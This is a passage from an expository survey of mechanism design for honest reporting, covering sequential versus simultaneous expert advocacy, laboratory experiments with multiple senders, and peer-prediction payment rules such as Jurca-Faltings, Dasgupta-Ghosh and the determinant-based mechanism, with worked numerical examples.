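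In the example, the allies don't need to confer, because once the first speaker has claimed 0, the others prefer to repeat it, just as the second of two like-minded experts did in the last section.

### Opponents who speak in turn

The remaining arrangement is what Vaccari calls public advocacy, in which people with opposed interests speak publicly, one after the other. Suppose the head of sales reports *r*₁, and the head of finance hears it and then reports *r*₂. If she reports a loss, the board drops the product whatever he says. If *r*₁ is zero or more, the board launches unless he meets this condition:

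*r*₂ ≤ min(*r*₁ − 10, 0)

Her report thus sets his burden of proof. If she claims a profit of 6 million, he must report a loss of at least 4 million to stop the launch. If the profit really were 6 million, that lie would cost him 10, which is everything he stands to gain. We assume that he tells the truth when lying would only let him break even, so a reported loss of 4 million shows that her claim was too high.

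Suppose the product would actually lose 3 million. The table shows what happens if she denies it.

| Her report | Cost to her | He must report | Cost to him | His net gain from rebutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | -10 or lower | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | -7 or lower | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | -4 or lower | 1 | 9 |

He rebuts every lie she tells, so she gains nothing from the effort of lying. Larger lies take her more effort to tell and are easier for him to rebut. Her best option is to admit the loss, and he can then tell the truth too.

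If she truthfully reports that the product would earn 5 million, stopping the launch would cost him 10, and he has no reason to try. If she claims 8 million instead, he only has to report a loss of 2 million to stop it. That costs him 7, so he blocks a launch that would have gone ahead if she had told the truth.

The board could set a stricter burden by requiring a report of -10 or lower whenever she claims that the product wouldn't lose money. Vaccari shows that both burdens, and any in between, lead to honest reports. The lighter burden requires the head of finance to prove only that she lied, while the stricter one requires him to prove that the product would lose money.

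The stricter burden is easier for the board to justify. He gains on balance from reporting -10 if the launch would make a loss, and not otherwise, so the board can draw the right conclusion from whether he meets the burden. Under the lighter burden, he can sometimes stop a profitable launch only because she exaggerated.

If the board consulted only the head of finance, he would have to report -10 to prove even a small loss. When she speaks first, he needs to do this only if she denies the loss. The threat of his rebuttal gives her no reason to deny it, so he never has to make a report that would hurt him.

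This doesn't work with sealed reports. If the true figure is -3 and he honestly reports it, she can claim 0, and his report falls short of the required -10. To protect himself, he would have to report -10 whenever there would be a loss, even when she is honest. Speaking in turn caused trouble in the last section because an expert who heard a false report might prefer to let it stand, but here the board rewards him for challenging it.

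Conferring doesn't help the two opponents either. A launch helps one and hurts the other, so no set of reports makes both better off than honesty does. The equilibrium is therefore strong as well as coalition-proof.

Vaccari's proof covers joint lying but not payments between the liars. Suppose she falsely claims that the product would break even and then offers him 4 not to rebut the claim. Rebutting it would leave him with 3, so he accepts. She gains 10, minus 3 for the lie and 4 for the bribe, which leaves her with 3 instead of nothing. Such bribes also matter for the paid raters in a later section.

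The results for two or more sources are as follows.

| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Private, simultaneous reports | Honesty is an equilibrium, but not if they can confer | Two sources never report honestly in every case; three or more can, but not if they can confer |
| Public reports in turn | No honest equilibrium is coalition-proof | Honesty is an equilibrium even if they can confer |

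Vaccari calls these minimal arrangements, in which each person speaks once and the reports are either all private or all public. More elaborate arrangements can also work. For example, the board could hold more rounds after the public argument, since the first round would already have made lying pointless.

### When a condition fails

Public advocacy needs two informed people who want different things. If everyone who knows the facts wants a launch, the board can still get the truth by questioning them separately, as long as it can stop them from conferring. Simultaneous reporting is clearly better in that case. If the board can't keep them apart, no minimal arrangement gives it honest reports in every case.

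Lying must also carry a penalty. Without one, the head of finance could report -10 about any product, and the report would prove nothing. Vaccari notes that sources who can confer are then believable only when they argue against their own interests. If sources can't collude, the majority rule can still reveal the truth without a penalty, as can a debate with rebuttals in some cases. If the penalty for every lie exceeds what the liar could gain, any arrangement works.

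The burden of proof can be impossible to meet when lying costs too little. If a misreport cost only 0.1 per million, rebutting a claim of 0 would take a reported loss of 100 million, which is absurd for a product that cost 20 million to develop. Reports can also be non-numerical. Vaccari's 2022 draft gives an example with three possible reports, which amount to yes, no and an emphatic no. The emphatic no costs more than winning is worth if the right answer is yes, but less if it is no. A sworn statement might work as the emphatic no if the penalty for perjury is large enough.

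Adding a third option can make sealed reports from two opponents work. Suppose the board could also sell the whole product line for a small but certain sum, in which case both department heads would lose their jobs. If one head reported a profit and the other a loss, the board might well decide to sell, so neither would want to contradict an honest colleague. Vaccari finds that with a suitable third option, two opponents are enough whether they report simultaneously or in turn.

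A verifier with a continuous range of actions could threaten to take an extreme one if the reports conflict. According to the 2022 draft, this would require commitment, because the verifier wouldn't want to carry out the threat. A second source can help even if the reports aren't fully honest. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2007) study an arbiter and two parties who can falsify evidence at a cost. They find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

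Small errors are a problem for the lighter burden of proof. Suppose the true profit is 3 million, but the head of sales honestly estimates it at 3.5 million. The head of finance, who has the correct figure, then needs to report only -6.5 to stop the profitable launch. This costs him 9.5 and leaves him 0.5 ahead. Under the stricter burden, he would have to report -10, at a cost of 13. Even that burden can fail when the profit is close to zero. If the head of finance mistakenly expects a loss of 0.5 million, he will accept a cost of 9.5 to stop a launch that would have made a small profit. The 2022 draft leaves this case aside but notes that the verifier has more reason to consult additional people when sources make errors. Their errors are more likely to cancel out if nobody has adjusted a figure after hearing someone else's, which is a reason to keep the reports private.

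The case for public advocacy also depends on the board caring about waste. If the board cared only about making the right choice, it could consult the head of sales alone and require a claim of 10 million.

Vaccari presents the result as a reason for adversarial trials, in which opposing lawyers argue in front of a judge. This is compatible with keeping witnesses apart. Opposing lawyers want different verdicts, so they have good reason to challenge each other's claims, while two witnesses may be friends who would repeat each other's stories. But the lawyers' advantage depends on hearing each other. Vaccari's earlier study of opponents who report simultaneously finds that a judge who investigates alone may learn more than one who relies on the opponents, if the investigation is accurate enough and likely enough to succeed.

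## Laboratory experiments with two informed senders

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying students to play the verifier and the agents, who are called senders in this research. Each student's pay depends on what the verifier does after hearing from the senders.

### The same game with two timings

Bayindir, Gurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, compared simultaneous with sequential messages directly. In each round a computer picked payoff table A or B with equal probability and showed its choice to two senders. Each sender told the verifier that the table was A or that it was B, and could lie for free. The verifier then chose action U or action D. The payoffs were in Turkish lira:

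| Table | Verifier's action | Each sender earns | Verifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | U | 4.5 | 1 |
| A | D | 0.5 | 9 |
| B | U | 0.5 | 9 |
| B | D | 4.5 | 1 |

The verifier wants to choose D under table A and U under table B, and both senders want the opposite. If the message "A" were evidence for table A, the verifier would respond with D, so a sender who knew the table was A would say "B" instead. The messages therefore carry no information in equilibrium.

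Comparing the two messages doesn't help the verifier, who has no way to punish a disagreement. If one sender says "A" and the other says "B", choosing D rewards both senders if the table is B, and choosing U rewards both if it is A. Letting the senders speak in turn doesn't help either, because they always earn the same amount, so the second has no reason to expose the first.

Under either timing, then, each sender's messages should be true half the time. Theory doesn't determine how often the two messages agree, since two senders who always say "A" reveal as little as two who toss coins. But when the messages agree, they should be true half the time.

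The 92 students played in 23 groups of four. Each group stayed together for three treatments of 12 rounds each, and its members took turns as the two senders, the verifier and an observer who guessed the outcome. One treatment used simultaneous messages and another used sequential ones, and their order varied between sessions. In the last treatment, the verifier chose the timing before each round.

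| | Simultaneous treatment | Sequential treatment | Verifier chose simultaneous | Verifier chose sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that were true | 54.0% | 53.3% | 49.0% | 52.3% |
| Rounds in which the messages agreed | 51.4% | 46.4% | 53.4% | 45.9% |
| Agreeing messages that were true | 58.2% | 54.5% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| Agreeing messages that the verifier followed | 56.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 55.1% |

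Senders told the truth slightly more often than theory predicts, but the excess could be due to chance. The 54 percent rate in the simultaneous treatment has a p-value of 0.083, meaning that if the real rate were 50 percent, chance would produce a result at least this far from it about 8 percent of the time. The p-value for the 58.2 percent of agreeing messages that were true is 0.054. Both values are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

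Gurdal, Ozdogan and Saglam (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Simultaneous versus Sequential Messages*, had already reported the same data and called both results significant. They concluded that the extra honesty seen in games with one sender persists when a second sender reports simultaneously. The 2020 article changes only the standard of proof and concludes that the extra honesty becomes insignificant.

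The differences between the two timings are even less certain. Each treatment produced 552 messages, so the gap between 54.0 and 53.3 percent is about four messages. The messages agreed in 142 of 276 simultaneous rounds and 128 of 276 sequential ones. Even if every round were independent, chance would produce a 14-round gap or larger roughly one time in four. The article tests most of the rates against 50 percent but doesn't test the two timings against each other.

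In the sequential treatment, first senders told the truth exactly half the time. Second senders told the truth 54 percent of the time after hearing a truth and 58.9 percent of the time after hearing a lie. Gurdal and colleagues test the 58.9 percent against one half and report a p-value of 0.083, but neither paper tests it against the 54 percent. A real difference between these two rates wouldn't contradict the theory. If second senders always contradicted the first, the rates would be 0 percent after a truth and 100 percent after a lie, and the verifier would still learn nothing.

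A 2019 draft of the article suggests that some senders dislike lying and that their dislike depends on what they have heard. The draft estimates a model in which players make random errors and lying has a psychological cost. The estimated cost is 1.94 lira for a second sender who has just heard a lie and 0.10 lira, indistinguishable from zero, for a first sender. The estimates are very imprecise (the 95 percent interval for the larger one runs from 0 to 4.08), and the published article omits the model.

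Bayindir and colleagues advise someone who only combines two opinions to get them simultaneously, because agreeing messages were more common and more often true in the simultaneous treatment. One reason to doubt this advice is that in the last treatment, where verifiers chose the timing, agreeing messages were true less often in simultaneous play (50.2 percent) than in sequential play (62.5 percent). A verifier who can use the order of speaking might also prefer sequential messages. Always believing the second sender would have been right about 56 percent of the time in the sequential treatment. In the simultaneous treatment, believing agreeing messages and tossing a coin otherwise would have been right about 54 percent of the time.

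The verifiers had no clear preference, choosing simultaneous messages in 152 of 276 rounds. In the sequential treatment, they followed agreeing messages more than half the time, a statistically significant result (p = 0.036). The article counts this as evidence against the theory, but a verifier who learns nothing from the messages loses nothing by following them, so the theory is consistent with verifiers following them at any rate.

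### One opponent or two

The senders in that game wanted the same thing and could lie for free. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) studied senders who had opposite interests and had to pay to lie, like the heads of sales and finance in the last section. It compared partial reporting, in which only one of the two informed senders reported, with full reporting, in which both reported privately.

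A computer drew a whole number between -100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to both senders. The verifier guessed whether it was positive or negative, earning 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One sender earned 1,200 points if the verifier guessed positive and 400 otherwise, and the other sender's payoffs were reversed. A sender lost 8⅓ points for every unit by which their report differed from the truth. Changing the verifier's guess gained a sender 800 points, so misreporting by more than 96 units would lose more points than it could gain.

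The 192 students kept the same role for 30 rounds but joined a new random group each round, which prevented them from building reputations. Each student took part in only one of the two arrangements.

| | One sender reports | Both senders report |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Points spent on misreports per group and round | 86 | 182 |

The second report didn't reliably help the verifier, but it consistently reduced both senders' earnings because together they spent about twice as much on lies as one sender did alone.

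Verifiers guessed correctly 95 percent of the time when the two reports had the same sign, but only 49 percent of the time when the signs differed. Since the overall rate was 74 percent, the signs must have matched in about 54 percent of rounds. A second report therefore left verifiers almost certain in about half the rounds and guessing in the rest. A single report gave them moderate confidence in every round, and overall accuracy was about the same.

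When the reports conflicted, the verifiers could have averaged them and guessed the sign of the result. The published figures imply that this simple rule would have been right about 71 percent of the time, slightly less often than the verifiers were. A more sophisticated rule might have done better than either.

Theory doesn't predict which arrangement should work better here, because each has several equilibria. In some, the verifier is always right. For example, it can refuse to guess "positive" unless the sender who wants that guess reports at least 96, much as the board in the last section could insist on a claim of 10 million. The students didn't settle on such a strict rule. In another equilibrium, both senders often lie and the verifier follows the average report, which makes it right only 62 percent of the time. Students in the verifier's role were right more often than this because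 the senders lied less. When the facts were against them, senders claimed the wrong sign 46 and 41 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 60 percent.

These results fit Vaccari's conclusion, discussed in the last section, that two opponents who report privately won't always be honest. As a remedy, he proposed letting the second opponent hear the first. Albertazzi and colleagues planned a treatment with sequential reports but ran out of funding before they could run it.

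### Combining reports on two questions

In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's method with 249 students. The method is for decisions with two parts, and the verifier takes different information from each expert.

The truth was a pair of positions, one on each of two circles marked in degrees. Two senders saw both positions and simultaneously recommended a position on each circle. The verifier then chose a position on each, and each player earned more the closer the chosen positions were to that player's ideal. Because a circle has no ends, no pair of recommendations could point to an impossible answer, which ruled out the conflicts that force a verifier to threaten punishment.

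In the easiest version, each sender was unbiased on one circle and wanted the verifier to be 60 degrees off on the other. The verifier only had to follow the unbiased sender on each circle. Vespa and Wilson scored the results from 0, if the verifier learned nothing, to 100, if it chose the exact truth. The average over the last five rounds was 77, and in nearly a quarter of cases the verifier picked the one correct combination out of 129,600.

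In the hardest version, one sender wanted the first position 45 degrees too low and the other wanted it 45 degrees too high. Both wanted the second position 45 degrees too high. Both senders were now biased on both circles, but the verifier could still work out the truth if each sender exaggerated equally on both circles.

Suppose the true positions are 100 and 200. One sender exaggerates by 40 degrees and reports 60 and 240, and the other exaggerates by 60 and reports 160 and 260. The verifier can reason as follows:

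1. On the first circle, the senders exaggerate in opposite directions and their reports are 100 degrees apart, so their exaggerations add up to 100.
2. On the second circle, they exaggerate in the same direction and their reports are 20 degrees apart, so one exaggeration is 20 larger than the other.
3. The exaggerations are therefore 40 and 60. Removing them from the reports gives 100 and 200.

The verifiers didn't do this. The average score fell to 39, and to 56 in a version between the two extremes. Vespa and Wilson found that the verifiers treated each circle as a separate problem. On the first, most averaged the two reports, which in this example gives 110. On the second, most took the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount, often about 45 degrees, which gives 195.

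These are sensible ways to handle each circle alone, but they ignore what one circle reveals about the other. Some of the loss occurred because the senders didn't always exaggerate equally on both circles. Given the reports they sent in the hardest version, the combined method would have scored 72, and the best method that treated the circles separately would have scored 59. The verifiers scored less than 59, partly because they sometimes averaged the reports around the wrong side of the circle.

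In a separate experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, which Vespa and Wilson describe, the senders could send combinations of messages that pointed to an impossible answer. The verifiers learned less when such combinations were available. This fits the theory of Ambrus and Takahashi, in which infeasible policies make full revelation harder to sustain.

### Exaggeration and second opinions

A second opinion seems to add little when there is only one question. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) had senders speak in turn and varied the number of senders, the size of their biases and whether they were biased in the same direction. Verifiers did no better with two senders than with one, whether the two had similar or opposing biases. This matches Krishna and Morgan's prediction for experts biased in the same direction, but not their prediction that two opposed experts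 always help.

One possible reason is that a single sender already revealed more than theory predicts, which left less for a second sender to add. Senders seemed to exaggerate in a simple way, and verifiers seemed to expect this and discount what they heard. Minozzi and Woon found that verifiers extracted the same amount of information in every version of the game, even though the senders' messages differed.

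Verifiers can discount an exaggeration more easily if they know which way the sender is biased. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) describes an experiment in which two senders reported simultaneously and each sender's bias was private. The senders again revealed more than theory predicts, but they increasingly exaggerated as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. Senders in short experiments may therefore be honest partly because they are inexperienced.

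Albertazzi and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Battaglini and others in which senders reported simultaneously on a single question. A second expert didn't improve the verifier's decisions there either. This experiment differed from Minozzi and Woon's sequential experiment in more than timing, so comparing the two doesn't show that timing makes no difference.

### Testing timing where it should matter

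None of these experiments varies the timing of reports in a game where theory predicts that it matters. Bayindir and colleagues vary it in a game where theory predicts that messages are worthless whatever the timing. Their results are compatible with that prediction, but they can't show whether hearing another report helps a liar when honest reporting is possible.

The rule of taking the lower of two reports would allow a better test. An experimenter could give both senders an upward bias, run the game with simultaneous and with sequential reports, and see whether the second sender repeats the first sender's exaggeration after hearing it.

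Human verifiers would complicate even this test, because they might not follow the rule. Senders who expect a verifier to average the reports have good reason to exaggerate, so their lies wouldn't show that the theory is wrong about senders. Vespa and Wilson suggest replacing the verifier with a computer that follows a fixed, announced rule. They also propose using computerized verifiers to study collusion. Their example is the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark interest rate calculated by surveying banks, discarding the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest. Discarding extremes limits how far one dishonest bank can move the rate, but investigators alleged that bankers had coordinated their answers. An experiment could measure how many senders must coordinate, and how closely, before such a rule fails.

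## Raters scored against one another's reports

In most of the cases so far, the agents have all known the same fact exactly, so conflicting reports meant that somebody was lying. Suppose instead that the owner of a website asks customers to rate a plumber. Each customer has seen one job, and even a good plumber sometimes does a bad one, so two honest customers may disagree. The owner can't inspect the work and will never learn how good the plumber is.

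Payments can still reward honest ratings if the customers' experiences are correlated. A customer whose sink still leaks will expect more complaints from others than a customer whose sink works. Peer scoring (usually called peer prediction in the literature) uses this difference by paying raters according to how well their reports fit the reports of others.

### Side bets and scoring rules

An early version of the idea comes from auction theory. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) showed that when bidders know something about each other, a seller can sometimes earn as much as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller uses lotteries that cost liars more than honest bidders.

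Suppose two bidders each value a painting at either $6 or $10, and their valuations match 80 percent of the time. Anyone who claims $6 has to take a side bet that pays $2 if the other bidder also claims $6 and loses $8 if not. Honest bidders break even on average, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. A bidder who values the painting at $10 but claims $6 wins the bet only 20 percent of the time and loses $6 on average, which is more than the $4 the lie could save.

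Some bidders can't afford to lose $8, or won't risk it. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions*, a 2003 report, cites earlier work by Robert showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. The bet also works only because the two kinds of bidder have different expectations about their rival. Otherwise, they would value every side bet equally. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006), Heifetz and Neeman question how often bidders' beliefs about others reveal their own preferences.

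Peer scoring usually sets the stakes with a proper scoring rule, a tool that Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts. A scoring rule *R*(*p*, *o*) gives a forecast *p* a score once the outcome *o* is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes *p* expects a higher score from reporting *p* than from reporting any other forecast *q*:

E*ₚ*[*R*(*p*, *o*)] > E*ₚ*[*R*(*q*, *o*)] for every *q* ≠ *p*

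The quadratic rule is one example. It doubles the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. A forecaster who reports a 2/3 chance of rain scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if it rains and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance is 2/3, the expected score is 5/9. Claiming to be certain of rain would score 1 if it rained and −1 if it didn't, for an expected score of only 1/3.

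Ratings can't be checked against an observed outcome the way weather forecasts can. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) uses another rater's report instead. Raters report only what they observed, without stating any probabilities. The verifier calculates what someone with that observation would expect another rater to report, then scores this forecast against the other rater's actual report. If the other rater is honest, a rater who reports honestly is scored on the forecast they actually believe, which has the highest expected score. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

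### Two raters and one rule

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work through a small example with AI agents in mind, but the calculation is the same for people. Two raters, here called Mia and Noah, each privately observe H or L. Both observe H with probability 1/2, only Mia does with probability 1/4, and only Noah does with probability 1/4, so they never both observe L.

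If Mia observes H, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Noah did too. If she observes L, she knows that Noah observed H. The quadratic rule turns these beliefs into the following scores:

| Own report | Other rater reports H | Other rater reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

These are the forecaster's scores again, with Noah's report in place of the weather. If Noah is honest and Mia observes H, she expects a score of 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. If he is honest and she observes L, she expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty raises her expected score by 2/9 in both cases.

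Paying them only for agreeing wouldn't work here. If Mia observed L, she would know that an honest report would differ from Noah's, so she would report H.

The verifier can multiply the scores if a rater has another reason to lie. Suppose Mia would gain 1 from reporting an H as an L. Multiplying every score by 5 raises the advantage of honesty from 2/9 to 10/9, which is more than 1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any finite set of possible types, provided that each type has different beliefs about the other agents. They treat the result as a benchmark because it also requires a verifier that knows those beliefs and can raise the rewards without limit.

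Now suppose Noah reports first and Mia hears him say H. If she also observed H, telling the truth earns her 7/9 and lying earns her 1. The same rule now rewards lying, and multiplying the scores by 5 strengthens the incentive to lie.

Noah can predict this. If he reports H, Mia will report L whatever she observed, and he will score 1/9. If he reports L, she will report H, because 1/9 is better for her than −1, and he will score 1. He therefore always reports L and she always reports H, so neither report reveals anything about what they observed.

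The same pair of reports is also an equilibrium when Mia and Noah report simultaneously, but they would need a way to decide who says what. The one who always said H would earn only 1/9, compared with an average of 2/3 if both were honest.

### Why no payment rule survives shared signals

Different scores wouldn't have kept Mia honest after she heard Noah's report. Jurca and Faltings (2009) prove a general version of this in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. In their model, each rater observes good or bad service and submits a positive or negative report. Let τ(*r*, *n*) be the payment for report *r* when *n* of the other raters submit positive reports.

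Suppose the raters tell each other what they observed before reporting, and all but one of them then report honestly. The remaining rater now knows *n*. For honesty to be strictly best, the payments must satisfy two conditions:

- After bad service, τ(negative, *n*) must be greater than τ(positive, *n*).
- After good service, τ(positive, *n*) must be greater than τ(negative, *n*).

They can't both be true, because they compare the same two payments. The verifier doesn't see what service the rater received, so the payment can't depend on it.

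Without the conversation, the rater would have to guess *n*, and would guess differently after good service than after bad. The payments rely entirely on that difference. Once the rater knows *n*, the best the verifier can do is pay the same for either report. A small bribe could then persuade the rater to lie, as it could persuade an expert under the majority rule.

The proof applies equally to a rater who reads all the other reviews before writing one, but not to a rater who has seen only some of them, since the verifier can base the payment on the reviews that rater hasn't seen.

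### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

Raters can also make a plan before they observe anything. In Jurca and Faltings's main example, good plumbers satisfy 90 percent of their customers and bad ones 15 percent, and Alice starts out 80 percent sure that hers is good. If she gets good service, she puts the chance that another customer was satisfied at 87 percent, and if she gets bad service, at 39 percent. The website pays her $1.54 if her report and another customer's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

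If the other customer is honest, Alice expects $1.34 from honestly reporting good service and $0.34 from lying about it. After bad service, she expects $1.60 from honesty and $0.60 from lying. An honest customer earns about $1.40 on average.

But two customers who always report bad service earn $2.62 each, and two who always report good service earn $1.54 each, both more than honesty pays. Neither customer gains by departing from either plan alone, so both plans are equilibria, though uninformative ones, like babbling among experts. Jurca and Faltings show that when a rule of this kind uses only one other report, at least one such equilibrium always pays more than honesty.

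Using more reports doesn't solve the problem by itself. The cheapest rule that makes honesty an equilibrium pays raters only when all the reports agree, and raters who coordinate in advance can make sure they do.

The verifier could instead pay for near-agreement. Suppose the raters can all adopt the same plan but can't assign different roles or pay each other. To break up a plan in which everyone reports good service, the verifier must pay more for a lone negative report than for one more positive report. To break up the opposite plan, it must pay more for a lone positive report than for one more negative report. Honesty also requires that a negative report pay more at some number of positive reports from the others, and that a positive report pay more at some higher number. Given the first two conditions, neither number can be zero or the total number of other raters. With two other raters,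 the only number left is 1. With three, the verifier can use 1 and 2, so it needs at least four raters in total.

Jurca and Faltings prove that suitable payments exist for any group of four or more. For four of the plumber's customers, their formulas give roughly these amounts:

| Report | No others positive | One other positive | Two others positive | Three others positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
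| Negative | $0 | $12.40 | $0 | a tiny amount |
| Positive | a tiny amount | $0 | $6.30 | $0 |

An honest customer now earns about $1.83 on average. If all four always report good service, they earn nothing, and any one of them could gain a little by dissenting. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium in which everybody follows the same plan without randomizing.

This changes if the customers can take different roles. Suppose one of them always reports good service and the other three always report bad service. Those three earn $12.40 each time. The fourth earns almost nothing, but would earn nothing at all by also reporting bad service, so nobody wants to change.

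Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can rule out every plan of this kind. If honesty is strictly best when the others are honest, there must be some number *n* of positive reports from the others at which a positive report pays more than a negative one. Suppose *n* + 1 raters always report good service and the rest always report bad service. Each of the *n* + 1 is scored against *n* other positive reports, so they all want to continue. If one of the rest would rather switch, the switch makes *n* + 2 positive reporters. They all want to continue too, because each is scored against the same number of positive reports as the rater who just switched. Raters keep switching in this way until nobody else wants to or everyone reports good service. Either result is an uninformative equilibrium.

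The verifier can still make such equilibria unattractive. With four raters, Jurca and Faltings make the tiny payments for unanimous agreement instead of lone dissent. The customer who always reported good service would now do slightly better by joining the other three, and then all four would earn almost nothing. Besides honest reporting, the only equilibria without randomizing are the two in which everyone always gives the same report, and both pay far less than honesty. If at least one of the four is certain to be honest, the other three have no dishonest equilibrium.

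Bribes defeat this rule, as they can defeat public argument between two opponents. The three customers who report bad service earn $37.20 between them, while four honest customers expect a total of about $7.30, so the three can easily afford to pay the fourth to keep reporting good service. One person with four accounts doesn't need to pay a bribe. Jurca and Faltings point out that no payment rule will help if all the raters can collude and share the money, because the group will send whichever reports earn the most in total.

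### Scoring several tasks together

Another way to discourage uninformative reports is to compare ratings across several tasks. Suppose two students grade a pile of essays as high or low. Half the essays deserve each grade, and honest students agree on 80 percent of them. A rule Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 rewards agreement on the same essay but subtracts the agreement expected from the students' grades on other essays.

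Two honest students give the same essay the same grade 80 percent of the time. One student's grade for an essay matches the other's grade for a different essay 50 percent of the time, so each student earns 0.3 on average. Students who always write "high" always match in both comparisons, so they earn zero.

Real essays give a reader more information than "high" or "low", which can also give graders a reason to misreport. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, let graders form an impression on a continuous scale and ask them to report "high" if it is above some threshold. In one example, the average impression is 0 and the threshold is 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high" but thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that the other grader will do the same, so if the rule rewards only agreement, she does better by reporting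 "low".

If graders just above the threshold start to report "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above the new threshold have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone reports "low". Subtracting agreement across tasks can prevent this, but Frongillo and colleagues find that the rule often has only one workable threshold, which the teacher can't choose.

The determinant-based mechanism, which Yuqing Kong introduced in 2020, also compares several tasks. It doesn't require the verifier to know how the raters' observations are correlated. In the simplest case, two students grade four essays, which the verifier divides into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both students give one essay a high grade and the other a low grade and agree on which is which. It scores −1 if they disagree on which is which, and 0 if either student gives both essays the same grade.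 Each student's payment is the product of the scores for the two pairs. (The name comes from the general version, in which each score is the determinant of a table counting the combinations of grades.)

Kong proved that honesty maximizes a student's expected payment whatever the others do, as long as everyone applies the same grading strategy separately to each essay. But students who receive all four essays at once can choose the four grades together. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, finds that honesty is then no longer best against every strategy. It is still a best response to students who grade each essay separately, so it remains an equilibrium.

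Suppose each essay is equally likely to deserve either grade, and both students can always tell which. If they are honest, a pair of essays scores 1 when the two deserve different grades, which happens half the time. Both pairs score 1 a quarter of the time, so the average payment is 1/4. If both students write "high, low, high, low" without reading anything, they earn 1 every time. An honest student whose partner does this earns zero on average.

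Keeping the grades sealed doesn't prevent this, because the students only need to know the order of the essays. Drawing the pairs at random after the students have submitted their grades wouldn't be enough either, because two of the three possible pairings would still pay 1, for an average of 2/3.

Even when honesty is a best response, a student who swaps "high" and "low" throughout earns just as much. Frongillo notes that the proof depends on ties like this, and that these ties disappear when graders have more detailed impressions than they can report. In that case, the mechanism generally doesn't make honesty an equilibrium.

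### Letting raters report in turn

Peer scoring can still work when reports arrive in turn, as long as raters don't know the report that will determine their payment. An early version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) scores each buyer's report by how well it predicts the report of a later buyer. In the example with Mia and Noah, the verifier could let Mia hear Noah's report and then score her against a third rater who hasn't reported yet. The verifier would have to calculate new scores, because Noah's report might change what Mia expects the third rater to say.

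A sequence can also help a verifier that doesn't know how the raters' observations are correlated. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, have the raters supply that knowledge themselves. With three customers, Ann, Ben and Carla, their method works as follows:

1. All three submit ratings simultaneously.
2. The verifier shows Ann's rating to Ben, who predicts Carla's rating.
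3. The verifier scores Ben's prediction against the rating that Carla has already submitted, and pays both Ann and Ben according to the score.

Each customer takes every role once. Ann has a reason to be honest because a false rating would make Ben's prediction less accurate. Ben has a reason to predict honestly because the scoring rule is proper. He can't change his own rating after seeing Ann's because he has already submitted it.

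The method requires that Ben can learn something about Carla's observation from Ann's that he can't learn from his own. Some condition of this sort is unavoidable, because Zhang and Chen prove that if two observations lead a rater to the same beliefs about everyone else's, no method that doesn't check the facts can make honesty strictly best. The rater would be equally happy to submit either report after either observation.

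In *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an undergraduate thesis from 2013, Zhang states the timing requirement explicitly. Ann mustn't know Carla's rating when she submits her own, and Ben mustn't know it when he makes his prediction. The thesis also describes a version with no second round, in which Ben submits a separate prediction for each rating Ann might give instead of waiting to see her rating. On a five-star scale, he has to state 25 probabilities instead of 5.

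Although the one-round version requires more of raters, it may suit an online survey better because respondents can submit everything when they arrive and then leave. From the third respondent on, the verifier can calculate the payment immediately, using two earlier respondents' reports. In the two-round version, raters must wait for the others' ratings before they can make a prediction. Simultaneous reporting, meaning that raters report without knowing the other reports, is therefore more practical than two rounds when people arrive at different times.

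Seeing earlier reports does less harm if the truth will eventually come out. In a prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns however much their revision improves the forecast's final score. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, note that traders who can report only once will report truthfully, even though they see the current forecast. They can't profit by matching or contradicting earlier traders, because they are scored against the outcome.

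Traders may choose to wait, however. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe an event with a 2 percent chance of happening and traders whose information is wrong 20 percent of the time. The third report improves the forecast most on average, so a trader who expects to be first would rather let others report first.

### When information is costly

Zhang and Chen point out that a verifier can turn any sequential procedure into a simultaneous one by asking agents in advance how they would respond to every possible earlier report. So if no simultaneous procedure can make honest reporting possible, no sequential one can either. But this assumes the agents already have their information. If getting it takes effort, hearing earlier reports can help them decide whether to make that effort.

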